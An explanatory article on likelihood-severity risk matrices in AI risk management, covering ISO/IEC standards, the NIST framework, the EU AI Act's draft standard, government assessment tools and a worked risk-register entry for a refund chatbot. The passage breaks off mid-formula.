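# Likelihood-severity matrices in AI risk management guidance and frontier AI frameworks

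## What a likelihood-severity matrix is

A likelihood-severity matrix sorts risks by how probable they are and how bad they would be. An assessor grades each possible harm on both, and a fixed rule turns the two grades into a level of risk, such as "low" or "high". Highway builders, hospitals, water utilities and counter-terrorism analysts used such matrices well before anyone applied them to AI. They now appear in AI standards, in companies' lists of AI risks, and in the policies that AI developers publish on the most serious dangers of their most capable models. Some AI documents, however, use the word "matrix" for something that has no rule for combining the grades, and others multiply the grades without drawing a grid.

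### The basic terms

Likelihood is the chance of something happening. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose risk vocabulary India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), deliberately defines the word broadly. It covers chances that people measure and chances that they judge, whether expressed in words or figures, while "probability" is reserved for a number between 0 and 1. In the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes likelihood as a score that risk assessors assign from evidence, experience and expert judgement, which differs from the statistical meaning of the term. NIST ties every likelihood to a stated time frame, because a 10% chance of a data breach within six months is a very different risk from a 10% chance within ten years.

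Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Standards more often use the terms "consequence" or "impact". ISO's "consequence" is broader than severity because it includes good outcomes as well as bad. Severity can be measured as a sum of money or a number of deaths, or described with a word such as "major".

ISO defines the level of risk as the magnitude of a risk, expressed as the combination of consequences and their likelihood. It doesn't specify how to combine them, and most of the confusion about matrices in AI documents starts there. Multiplying a probability by a dollar loss satisfies the definition, and so does reading a colour off a chart.

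*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the standard critique of the method, defines a risk matrix as a table that maps frequency and severity ratings to levels of risk priority. A risk score is a single number calculated from those ratings, usually by multiplying them.

A risk register is a record rather than a method. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Register* describes it as a central record of current risks for a given scope or organisation. Registers often hold scores from a matrix, but they don't have to. The template in NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), where ERM stands for enterprise risk management, has columns for likelihood, impact and "exposure", which is the product of the two. An organisation can fill those columns with probabilities and dollar amounts without using a matrix.

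In many registers, each risk is rated twice. Inherent risk is the level before controls, which are the safeguards an organisation puts in place, and residual risk is the level after them. ISO defines only residual risk. It cautions that residual risk can include unidentified risks and that controls do not always have the intended effect.

The figure before mitigation is often a convention rather than an estimate. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) introduces BenchRisk, a method for scoring the ways AI benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, can mislead their users. BenchRisk starts every failure mode at a likelihood of 1.0, as if it were certain, and lowers the figure as a benchmark's authors add mitigations. The starting value is a sensible worst-case baseline, but it is not a forecast and is not comparable with a residual rating from another source.

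### Four things that pass for a matrix

The classic form of a likelihood-severity matrix is a lookup grid. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques that developers of artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries, describes how to build one. The organisation writes a severity scale and a likelihood scale, typically with three to five grades each, and fixes the time horizon for likelihood. It then writes a priority scale, also with three to five grades, and assigns a priority to every cell. It can add decision rules, for example that staff must always treat a risk with the highest grade on both axes. The assessor has to settle the cells by judgement before placing any particular risk in the grid, as *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out.

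People fill in the cells of a lookup grid by hand, so the grid can reflect preferences that multiplying the two scores cannot. Koessler and Schuett suggest that an AI company could weight severity more heavily than likelihood. A harm of the highest severity and medium likelihood would then get top priority, while a harm of medium severity and the highest likelihood would get second priority. Multiplying scores on two 1-to-5 scales would rank these harms equally, since 5 x 3 and 3 x 5 are both 15.

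A multiplied score is often shown as a grid. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft AI standards, describes a risk matrix as a heatmap in which each cell shows the severity score weighted by the likelihood score, usually on scales from 1 to 5. Such a grid is only a multiplication table. With 1-to-5 scales, its 25 cells hold 14 different numbers, and someone still has to choose the cut-offs that make a number "high" or "acceptable".

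Other multiplied scores have too many factors to fit on a two-way grid. The chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards from 1 to 64, according to passages from its policy reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The score is frequency times the sum of duration and speed of onset, times the sum of detectability and predictability. A hazard that is hard to notice therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one that is easy to notice.

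Other tables rate likelihood and severity but have no rule for combining the ratings. Such a table might list one AI misuse as "likelihood medium, severity high" and another as "likelihood high, severity medium". Two managers could use it to defend opposite priorities because it doesn't show which risk ranks higher. NIST's 2012 guide notes that experts who rely on their own experience can reach significantly different results, and that assessments are easier to repeat when qualitative values are combined using tables or other well-defined functions. Sometimes it is more honest to keep ratings separate, and NIST also allows assessors to express risk as several values, one for each type of impact, when a single value would blur them. But a table that doesn't combine likelihood and severity gives no level of risk, whatever its heading.

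The last group of grids measures something other than likelihood and severity. NIST's guide has an example, a five-by-five lookup grid with likelihood on both axes. One axis is the chance that a threat event begins, the other is the chance that it does harm once it has begun, and each cell gives an overall likelihood. That likelihood is one input to a risk rating. The grid also shows that cells in a lookup grid need not be the product of the two axis values. An event that is very likely to begin but very unlikely to do harm gets "low", while one that is unlikely to begin and very unlikely to do harm gets "very low". On NIST's accompanying 0-to-10 scale, "very low" counts as 0, so multiplying would give 0 for both events.

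Koessler and Schuett describe two more variants. In one, when the probability is too uncertain to grade, the company replaces likelihood with vulnerability, a judgement of how well its safeguards would hold. The other is the cross-impact matrix, which records how far one event would raise or lower the chance of another. The word "matrix" can be used even more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a "harm matrix" that centres on impacts on people and institutions and is not a rule for combining likelihood with severity.

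### Two harms on a 1-to-5 scale

The scales in Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue are a convenient test because they are concrete and were written with general-purpose AI in mind. Likelihood 1 means a chance below 1%, and likelihood 5 a chance above 90%. Severity 1 means mild inconvenience to the user, and severity 5 means a death or financial damage above about $10 million. Putting a death and a sum of money in the same grade is a moral judgement, and any severity scale that covers several kinds of harm requires a similar one. The two grades are multiplied, and risks with a higher product get more attention. Gipiškis and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and do not prescribe when to use them. They also do not specify the middle grades or the period the likelihood covers.

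The example therefore assumes a period of one year, with likelihood 3 meaning a 10–50% chance and severity 4 meaning a loss of $1–10 million. Harm A might be recurring fraud through a company's chatbot, and Harm B a rare failure that spreads through many customers' systems at once.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 30% | 0.1% |
| Loss if it happens | $2 million | $20 billion |
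| Likelihood grade | 3 | 1 |
| Severity grade | 4 | 5 |
| Risk score | 12 | 5 |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.6 million | $20 million |

The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss, or roughly the harm's average yearly cost over a very long period. B's expected loss is about 33 times A's, but A scores more than twice as high, so a company that works down its list by score will deal with A first. Expected loss is not the only reasonable measure, but the usual alternative ranks B even further above A, because a company that could not survive a $20 billion loss has reason to give B more weight than its average cost suggests.

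Part of the problem is that the top severity grade has no upper limit. Every loss above $10 million gets a 5, so B's loss, two thousand times that threshold, counts the same as one that barely exceeds it. If B's loss were a thousand times larger, at $20 trillion, its expected cost would rise to $20 billion a year, but its score would stay at 5. AI severity scales commonly have an open-ended top grade. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) grades impact from 0 to 3, and its top grade covers harm "such as prolonged outage, large scale integrity failure, or systemic loss of trust", with no upper limit. Koessler and Schuett propose adding a "global" grade above "catastrophic", which helps with the worst harms, though the new grade is also open-ended.

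Multiplying the grades introduces a further error. Grades put harms in order without fixing the distance between one grade and the next, but multiplication treats a 4 as twice a 2. The result can be absurd even without the assumed middle bands. For example, an almost certain mild inconvenience (5 x 1) gets the same score as a catastrophe of any size with a chance just under 1% (1 x 5).

The ranking by product also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If the five severity grades are numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead of 1 to 5, A scores 3,000 and B scores 10,000, so B ranks first, although the grades keep their order and definitions and neither harm has changed. Another possible fix is to add the original grades, which is correct when each grade marks an equal multiple of the one below, as on a logarithmic scale. A still leads, by 7 to 6, because the top severity band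 is open-ended and its grade doesn't reflect most of B's loss.

Multiplying likelihood by severity is sound when both are real quantities. In an example from NIST's 2025 guidance, a company's security leaders estimate a 60% chance of an attack on the payroll system and a most likely loss of $2 million, and record an exposure of $1.2 million. The company can compare that figure with the price of a safeguard. It can't do the same with a score of 12, which has no meaning outside the spreadsheet. NIST's 2012 guide calls methods that use such scores "semi-quantitative" and describes their values and meanings as "not maintained in other contexts".

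*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for their levels. It also criticizes the frequent use of 1-to-5 scales without a clear account of what the values mean numerically.

Scores also depend on how finely the company divides its risks. Suppose it replaces its single entry for harm A with forty entries, one for each variety of chatbot fraud, each with a 0.75% yearly chance of a $2 million loss. The total expected loss is still $0.6 million. But each entry now has likelihood 1 and severity 4, for a score of 4, so all forty rank below B, even though the original entry ranked above it. Adding the forty scores together doesn't solve the problem, because the total of 160 is meaningless on a scale that stops at 25.

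Koessler and Schuett warn about this effect and advise companies to describe all their risks at a similar level of detail. This is hard with AI because the natural units of risk vary so much. A company can enter "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" as one risk, or enter a separate risk for each safeguard that a user might get around while preparing such an attack.

### How general the problem is

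A and B are hand-picked, but pairs in which the more frequent harm is the milder one are common, and Cox showed that matrices do worst on exactly such risks. In a simple example, a matrix has two grades on each axis. Low-low means low risk, high-high means high risk, and the two mixed cells mean medium risk. Both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. True risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated medium, with a true risk of 0.035. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, with a true risk of 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a lower true risk than every low one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because a manager would do better choosing at random.

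His other complaints apply more widely. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, under 10%), and it can give the same rating to risks of very different size. Its categories are too coarse to guide spending on safeguards. Grading an uncertain harm takes interpretation, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects more examples of reversed rankings, including a fuel-leak case from Cox's article that involves a US military standard.

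Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much of this appears in real data. They graded twelve infections that transfused blood can carry, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 and severity criteria from Britain's National Health Service. Frequency and severity had a correlation of -0.81, the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix's "low" category lumped together risks that differed a thousandfold. But every infection the matrix rated medium carried more risk than every infection it rated low, and a reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial data points. They concluded that people should not abandon matrices entirely, but should use them to inform decisions, not to determine them.

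That is a fair defence of matrices for blood banks, but it applies only partly to AI. The researchers had a frequency estimate for every infection, spaced the grades on a logarithmic scale to suit the data, and found no high risks in their sample, probably because blood services had already reduced them. An assessor grading a catastrophic AI harm has none of these advantages. Koessler and Schuett concede that likelihoods for such scenarios may be very hard to obtain and that the available methods may yield highly speculative answers.

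### Why organisations still use them

Matrices are cheap, quick and easy to show to a board. A manager can place a possible AI catastrophe, a lawsuit and a leak of trade secrets on one page and argue about which deserves attention, and auditors can see where each was placed. Koessler and Schuett, who recommend matrices to AI companies despite the weaknesses they list, attribute much of their value to this shared picture. Habit and official encouragement also contribute to their use. Cox credits national and international standards with encouraging many organisations and consultants to adopt them.

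The alternative, fully quantitative assessment, also has more drawbacks than its advocates tend to admit. NIST's 2012 guide notes that it takes expert time and sometimes special tools, and that it becomes much less rigorous when subjective judgements are hidden in the figures. A guessed probability of 0.1% may be no better than a grade of 1, although it has the advantage that a critic can see the number and dispute it.

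The National Health Service requires a matrix to give consistent results when staff from different professions use it. However, the international standard on assessment techniques, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, lists significant variation between raters among the method's limitations, which weakens consistency as an argument for the matrix.

For many AI harms, people may only be able to rank severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defends ordered severity grades by arguing that it may be impossible to measure the distance between a psychological, a financial and a physical injury, but that people with different perspectives can still say which of two harms is worse. This argument supports using a severity scale, or a lookup grid in which someone decides each cell on its merits. It doesn't support multiplying the grades, because the product depends on the distances between them, which the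 argument treats as unknown.

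## Level of risk in AI standards and government guidance

ISO's definition of level of risk lets organisations combine likelihood and consequences however they like, and later AI standards have mostly kept that freedom. None of the main texts prescribes a risk matrix, though ISO's guidance on AI risk permits one. ISO's certifiable standard for managing AI requires organisations to determine a level of risk but does not specify how, and the playbook that accompanies NIST's AI framework suggests multiplying impact by likelihood. Printed matrices appear mainly in government-issued tools. The texts also differ on whose harm the severity grade should measure, which can affect the result more than the format does.

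### ISO/IEC 23894, clause by clause

ISO 31000 (2018) is the general standard on risk management, for any organisation and any kind of risk. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk can turn out well or badly. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adapts it to AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). It has the same clause structure as ISO 31000, and many of its clauses are a single sentence referring to that standard. It gives no AI-specific guidance on three of the eight principles of risk management.

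In *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, Deussen (2022), the standard's editor, told a standards workshop that ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements and offers no basis for certification. The standard still assumes that organisations will determine a level of risk, because clause 6.1 advises them to treat AI risks according to that level.

Clause 6.3.4 covers risk criteria, the choices an organisation makes before it assesses any risks. Deussen lists them: how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, which time-related factors matter, how to determine the level of risk, and how to account for several risks occurring together or in sequence. A company that wants a matrix would write its scales and fill in its cells at this stage, while one that prefers probabilities and dollars would specify those instead. The company could record the chatbot fraud from the earlier example as a score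 of 12 or as an expected loss of $0.6 million. Either fits the guidance, provided the company measures its other risks the same way.

The criterion about combined risks is harder to meet with a grid, because a cell describes one risk at a time. Clause 6.1 adds to the difficulty by recommending narrowly scoped risk management for individual AI projects, with lessons and escalations passed up to the strategic level. If ten project teams each record a small chance of the same kind of fraud, the board receives ten low ratings that don't show how large the combined risk is.

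Clause 6.4.3.2, on consequences, separates the impact on the business from the impact on individuals and on society. The organisation should consider how critical an impact is and whether it is tangible, and should provide the criteria behind any overall impact rating. The clause gives no grades or thresholds, so the organisation has to decide for itself how to compare the severity of different impacts, such as a wrongful arrest and a week-long outage.

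Clause 6.4.3.3 lets organisations express likelihood in words or numbers, as ISO standards usually do. The standard's table of principles is more useful on this subject. It notes that historical information about AI can be limited, expectations about the future can change quickly, and some systems continue to learn after release. A bank that estimates the likelihood of fraud from the years before it had a chatbot may therefore misjudge its current likelihood. The standard also notes that AI can change the likelihood of an organisation's existing risks, so a bank that introduces a new system may need to regrade existing risks as well as add new ones.

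In risk evaluation (clause 6.4.4), the organisation compares its results with its own criteria to see where it needs to do more. ISO 31000 allows several outcomes, including doing nothing further, analysing the risk again and reconsidering the objective. Two companies could record the same level of risk for the same product and both follow the guidance, even if one withdrew the product and the other sold it. An auditor can check that each company applied its criteria, but the standard gives the auditor no basis for judging the criteria too lax.

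### What a matrix can do, according to the IEC

ISO 31000 leaves the choice of technique to IEC 31010 (2019), a catalogue of methods for assessing risk. Entry B.10.3 covers the consequence-likelihood matrix and describes the method more candidly than most of the documents that recommend it. It lists the matrix's strengths as speed, ease of use and a clear display that can include different kinds of consequence.

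The entry devotes more space to the limitations. Designing a valid matrix requires expertise, and it is hard to write scales that apply across all of an organisation's circumstances. Like the critics, the entry also notes that raters disagree, which leaves the result open to manipulation, that ratings cannot be added together, and that the outcome depends on how finely the risk is described.

A matrix also requires assessors to enter one consequence per risk, but most failures have a range of outcomes, which is a particular problem for AI. If a medical chatbot gives wrong advice about doses, for example, there might be a 40% chance in a typical year that this causes somebody a mild inconvenience and a 0.5% chance that it kills somebody. On the 1-to-5 scales used earlier, the inconvenience has likelihood 3 and severity 1, for a score of 3, while the death has likelihood 1 and severity 5, for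 a score of 5. An assessor who multiplies the likelihood of the failure (3) by the severity of the death (5) would record 15, which is wrong for both outcomes. The IEC advises using the likelihood of the chosen consequence rather than of the event as a whole. This prevents the mismatch, but the assessor still has to choose which outcome to enter.

The IEC treats the likelihood-severity matrix as one of many techniques, suited to a first ranking of risks and to communicating them. Neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 prescribes a five-by-five grid, so citing either as authority for one overstates what the standard contains.

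### The mandatory part: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Independent auditors can certify organisations against it, so its "shall" statements are more binding than the "should" statements in ISO/IEC 23894.

Clause 6.1.2 requires a defined process for assessing AI risk, designed so that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results. The organisation must assess the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", their realistic likelihood. It must determine levels of risk, compare them with its criteria and rank the risks for treatment. It must also keep records of the process.

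The organisation can choose its own method for doing this. Speeki, a compliance company that sells services around the standard, tells clients that qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative methods are all acceptable if the process is consistent and documented. That reading matches the clause, but the clause also requires consistent and comparable results, which a loosely worded matrix may not produce. If two trained assessors rate the same hiring tool "medium" and "high", the organisation has a documented process but still doesn't meet the requirement. An auditor could test this by having two teams grade the same ten risks separately and counting the disagreements.

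The phrase "where applicable" lets an organisation leave out likelihood for some harms, which is sensible where any figure would be invented. But the organisation must still determine a level of risk, and the standard gives no rule for doing so from severity alone.

### NIST's framework and its Playbook

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Following ISO 31000, it allows for both good and bad consequences. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It leaves risk tolerance to organisations, regulators and lawmakers.

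NIST's Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, suggests that organisations adopt scales for measuring an AI system's potential impact. It gives red-amber-green as an example of a qualitative scale, and simulations and econometric methods as alternatives. It also suggests a policy for reaching an overall risk measurement, for instance by multiplying or otherwise combining impact and likelihood, and recommends using the same scales for all of an organisation's AI systems.

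The Playbook's red-amber-green scale grades impact alone, although people often describe it as a simple risk matrix. A system that could do grave harm is red even if the harm is very unlikely. Combining the colour with a likelihood takes another rule, because "amber" can't be multiplied by 20%. Numbering the colours 1, 2 and 3 brings back the problem of arbitrary distances between grades, so a lookup grid of colour against likelihood would be safer. The Playbook permits such a grid but contains no warning against numbering the colours.

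NIST has also published a crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 23894. It places the assessment of consequences and likelihood under both Map, where an organisation identifies risks in their context, and Measure, where it analyses and tracks them. Risk evaluation falls under Measure, and treatment under Manage. An organisation can therefore follow both texts with a single process, but it should expect to grade each risk at least twice, first from a description of the intended use and later from test results. If the two grades differ, the later one should usually replace the earlier one because it is based on evidence about the system itself.

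### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standard

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm occurring and the severity of that harm. This definition comes from product safety, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for writers of safety standards, also uses it. Under it, a risk is always bad. ISO/IEC 23894 notes that using "risk" both in this sense and in another can often cause confusion.

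The AI Act's definition of risk does not require a matrix. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Commission's original proposal as separating unacceptable, high and limited risk. Legislators assigned these categories mostly by a system's purpose rather than with a matrix. Providers of high-risk systems must estimate likelihood and severity later, as part of the risk management system the Act requires.

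prEN 18228, a draft European standard, should explain how to do this. The May 2026 text, available through iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, repeats the product-safety definition of risk and defines severity as a measure of a hazard's possible consequences. A note adds that the measure need not be numerical. Probability includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same bad advice from an AI system can therefore carry less risk when given to a supervised doctor than to a patient alone at home, even if the system errs equally often in both settings.

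The document requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not set the acceptable level. It defines acceptable risk as risk accepted in a given context on the basis of society's current values. This limits providers more than ISO/IEC 23894 does, because they can no longer use their own appetite for risk as the reference point. The limit is still vague, so two providers of exam-marking software could interpret society's values differently, and a regulator would have to decide between them.

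The draft also has separate clauses on overall residual risk, which covers all of a system's hazards together. This requirement is hard to meet with a matrix, because a provider with thirty hazards, each rated "low" after controls, cannot add the ratings to get a total. It will need either estimates in a common unit or a reasoned judgement about the product as a whole. The judgement is less exact, but a regulator can read the reasoning behind it.

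As of late 2026, the standard is still a draft. Its working group finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A 12-week ballot among national standards bodies opened on 7 May 2026 (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, *naSRPS EN 18228:2026*, 2026). Germany's standards body took public comments from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

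Even after publication, the risk standard would gain its main legal effect only once the EU's Official Journal cites it. Companies that follow it would then be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, a related standard on quality management. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, so the risk standard could still be ready in time.

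To speed up publication, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive consultation, in which case the drafters deal with the comments in the next edition. A flaw that a commenter finds in the clause on estimating risk may therefore be published unchanged. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also criticised the process and called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work.

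### Government tools with a grid or a scale

Australia's pilot AI assurance framework, which its Digital Transformation Agency issued in 2024, has the plainest example of a matrix. It asks government agencies to place each risk of a proposed AI use on a five-by-five grid. The likelihood levels are rare, unlikely, possible, likely and almost certain, and the consequence levels are insignificant, minor, moderate, major and severe. Each cell gives a rating of low, medium or high. An agency that finds only low risks can stop after a short assessment, while higher ratings lead to a full one. An official who wants to avoid the paperwork therefore has a reason to choose "unlikely" over "possible". Having someone from outside the project check the ratings would be an easy safeguard.

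The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gives companies a two-by-two grid for rating the probability and severity of harm from an AI system's decision as low or high. The grid helps a company choose whether people should approve each decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to run alone. In the framework's example of an online shop recommending products, a bad recommendation does little harm, so the shop can automate the choice even if bad recommendations are common. Two grades work reasonably well here because the grid only has to support a rough decision about supervision, not rank hundreds of risks.

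Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, uses a scale of four impact levels with no likelihood axis. The levels range from I, for decisions with little or no effect that are reversible and brief, to IV, for very high impacts that are irreversible and perpetual. A department answers a questionnaire, and the resulting percentage puts the system in one of four equal bands. A witness quoted by openparliament.ca told a parliamentary committee that each level has its own compliance requirements. A strong score for safeguards lowers the impact score by 15%, so it can move a system at 55%, just inside Level III, down to Level II. The system then has lighter duties, even though it makes the same decisions. The level therefore mixes inherent and residual risk and is not comparable with a pure estimate of either.

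The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation with 46 member states, uses a different approach in HUDERIA, its 2024 methodology for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider a harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three together serve as a severity grade. Keeping them separate is an advantage over the Australian grid because assessors can still distinguish a slight harm to a million people from a ruinous one to ten people until somebody decides how to weigh them.

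### Whose harm counts

Researchers at the European Commission who study whether existing standards could support the AI Act have criticised ISO/IEC 23894 for addressing risk to the organisation rather than to the people its AI affects. The text supports this criticism, since its principles begin with the needs of the organisation, and ISO 31000's definition of risk depends on objectives, which in practice are the organisation's own. Deussen likewise described the standard as relating to "risks to the organization". The draft standard prEN 18228, by contrast, states that it is not intended for managing risks that organisations face.

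The difference changes what a severity grade measures. In a hypothetical case, a lender's AI system wrongly refuses loans to 400 people, each of whom loses $15,000 as a result. Few complain, and the lender settles with those who do. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Loss to the lender | Loss to people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 wrongful refusals | $200,000 | $6 million |
| The same, with the lender insured | $20,000 | $6 million |
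| Theft of the lender's trade secrets | $8 million | None |

The same grid, five grades and combining rule can produce different rankings, depending on whose harm counts as severity. If severity means loss to the lender, the theft ranks far above the refusals, and buying insurance lowers the severity of the refusals further. The refusals rank first if severity means harm to people outside the lender. The theft then drops off the list, and insurance makes no difference unless it pays the applicants.

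Deussen's list of risk treatments includes sharing a risk through contracts or insurance, retaining it by informed decision, and increasing it to pursue an opportunity. All three can be reasonable ways to manage a company's money. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of unsolved problems with the most capable AI systems, excludes risk transfer and acceptance from its definition of mitigation because neither reduces harm. It keeps ISO 31000's sequence of steps but takes the content of those steps mainly from the product-safety tradition.

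A severity scale based on an organisation's own losses can miss harm to other people. The draft standard prEN 18228 counts interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no loss and never learns of it. One of its examples is covert surveillance. A company that secretly watches people and is never found out may lose nothing, so it would record no severity on a scale of its own losses. The draft still requires the company to count the harm, although a scale in dollars would not help measure it.

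Scoring rights numerically can obscure legal differences between them. A scoring table in the law publication MediaLaws (2025), which has no official status, calculates severity for each right by averaging the intensity of the intrusion and the effort needed to remedy it, then combines the result with likelihood. Human dignity gets an intensity of 10 and a remediation effort of 2, for a severity of 6. The right to property gets the same scores, although EU law permits limits on property under certain conditions and treats dignity as inviolable. Averaging also lets an easy remedy offset much of the severity of a grave intrusion. The draft standard prEN 18228 offers a better starting point because it defines absolute and qualified rights separately, so an assessor can apply different criteria to each before any averaging.

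In defence of ISO/IEC 23894, Deussen explained that organisations consider impacts on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing their own risk, and that they should identify what is of value to each. The text supports this, since it advises organisations to look at effects on privacy, fairness, safety and human rights, and to talk to outsiders whom the system may affect. Deussen also conjectured that the various traditions follow comparable processes even where their scope differs. ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by requiring an assessment of consequences for individuals and societies. A newer standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, gives guidance on carrying out such an assessment and using the results in risk management.

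The reply answers the claim that these standards ignore people, but it is weaker on how they rank risks. A lender that follows ISO/IEC 23894 will probably notice and record the 400 refusals, but the guidance doesn't require it to count the applicants' $6 million in full when it compares the refusals with the theft. It may count only the part it bears itself through settlements, fines and bad press. That part tends to be smallest when the people harmed are poor, scattered or unaware of the harm.

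A company also needs to manage threats to itself, such as stolen trade secrets, which the product-safety approach does not cover. A practical solution is to give each risk two severity grades, one for the organisation and one for the people affected, and to set a separate limit for each. ISO/IEC 23894 permits this because the organisation chooses its own criteria. Averaging the two grades would defeat the purpose, because refusals graded 1 for the lender and 5 for the applicants would average 3 and look like a moderate problem for both.

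## The corporate AI risk register

Once a company has decided whose harm counts and how to grade it, it usually applies those decisions to the AI systems it uses through a risk register, with one row for each risk of each system. The international standards leave the contents of the row almost entirely to the company, so the detail tends to come from government toolkits, free templates and commercial software.

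### From guidance to a list of risks

A company starts by listing its AI systems, because it can't assess those it doesn't know about. The Australian Government's *AI register template* (2026) records each system's name, version, status and accountable owner. It lists systems rather than risks, and the government warns that it should not replace risk management.

The company then needs scales for likelihood and impact. It could borrow those in the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which was written for public bodies. Likelihood 1 means a chance below 5%, and grades 2 to 5 cover 5–20%, 20–50%, 50–80% and above 80%. Impact runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact. The likelihood table doesn't state a time period, so the company has to add one. A 3% chance gets a 1 on this scale but a higher grade on the scale in Gipiškis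 and colleagues' catalogue.

Next, staff identify the risks. Hicomply's *AI risk assessment*, a compliance vendor's guide, recommends doing this in a room with engineers, lawyers and frontline staff instead of circulating a form, and writing each risk as a cause and a consequence. For example, "The chatbot uses out-of-date refund terms, so customers give up refunds due to them" gives someone a more specific problem to fix than "Wrong answers".

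### A row for a refund chatbot

The *AI Risk Register Template* from ThinkTech, a non-profit, has columns for severity, likelihood, current controls, residual risk, owner and review date. A template of the same name from Aona, a software vendor, adds an inherent score and a second grading of severity and likelihood with controls in place. It colours scores below 6 green, 6 to 14 amber, and 15 or more red. The example below uses these columns and colours with the UK likelihood scale.

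Suppose an online shop's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year from customers who qualify for a refund averaging $50. In a test of 500 such questions, it wrongly denies the refund in 20. At that 4% error rate, customers would lose $200,000 a year if everyone who got a wrong answer gave up.

The shop defines the event as customers losing more than $100,000 in a year, which corresponds to an error rate above 2%. If it defined the event as "the chatbot gives wrong refund advice", the likelihood in a year would be practically 100%, even if the shop removed 99% of the errors.

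| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Customers lose more than $100,000 in a year because the chatbot wrongly tells them they don't qualify for refunds |
| Cause | The chatbot uses out-of-date refund terms |
| Likelihood before controls | 5 (above 80%) |
| Impact before controls | 3 |
| Inherent score | 15, red |
| Controls | The chatbot answers only from the current terms; staff check a sample of answers every week |
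| Likelihood and impact after controls | 2 (5–20%) and 3 |
| Residual score | 6, amber |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the refund terms or the AI model change |

The impact grade of 3 reflects the customers' losses, since the shop itself keeps the money that it wrongly refuses to pay back.

The head of customer service owns the risk, but engineers probably run the main control. Aona's template has a column for the control owner, the named role accountable for keeping the controls working. This column is useful when the risk owner and the control owner are different people.

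### What would justify the lower score

The controls reduce the score from 15 to 6 by lowering only the likelihood grade. To justify that, the shop needs to test the chatbot again with the controls on. Suppose it now wrongly refuses 5 customers out of 500, or 1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true error rate is probably below the 2% limit, though there is very roughly a 5% chance that it isn't. Refund terms and customers' questions will also change during the year. On this evidence, a likelihood grade of 2 is reasonable, but 1 would be optimistic.

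A small test would not be enough. Even if the chatbot made no errors in 50 questions, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, which is higher than the 4% measured before the controls.

Some banks already run tests of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review by Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, found that most of the banks it looked at had worked to collect test data suited to their own business. It gives the example of comparing AI answers to customers' queries with answers from in-house experts.

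A company can also grade the controls directly. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, give a formula in which each component has a grade from 1 to 5:

Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

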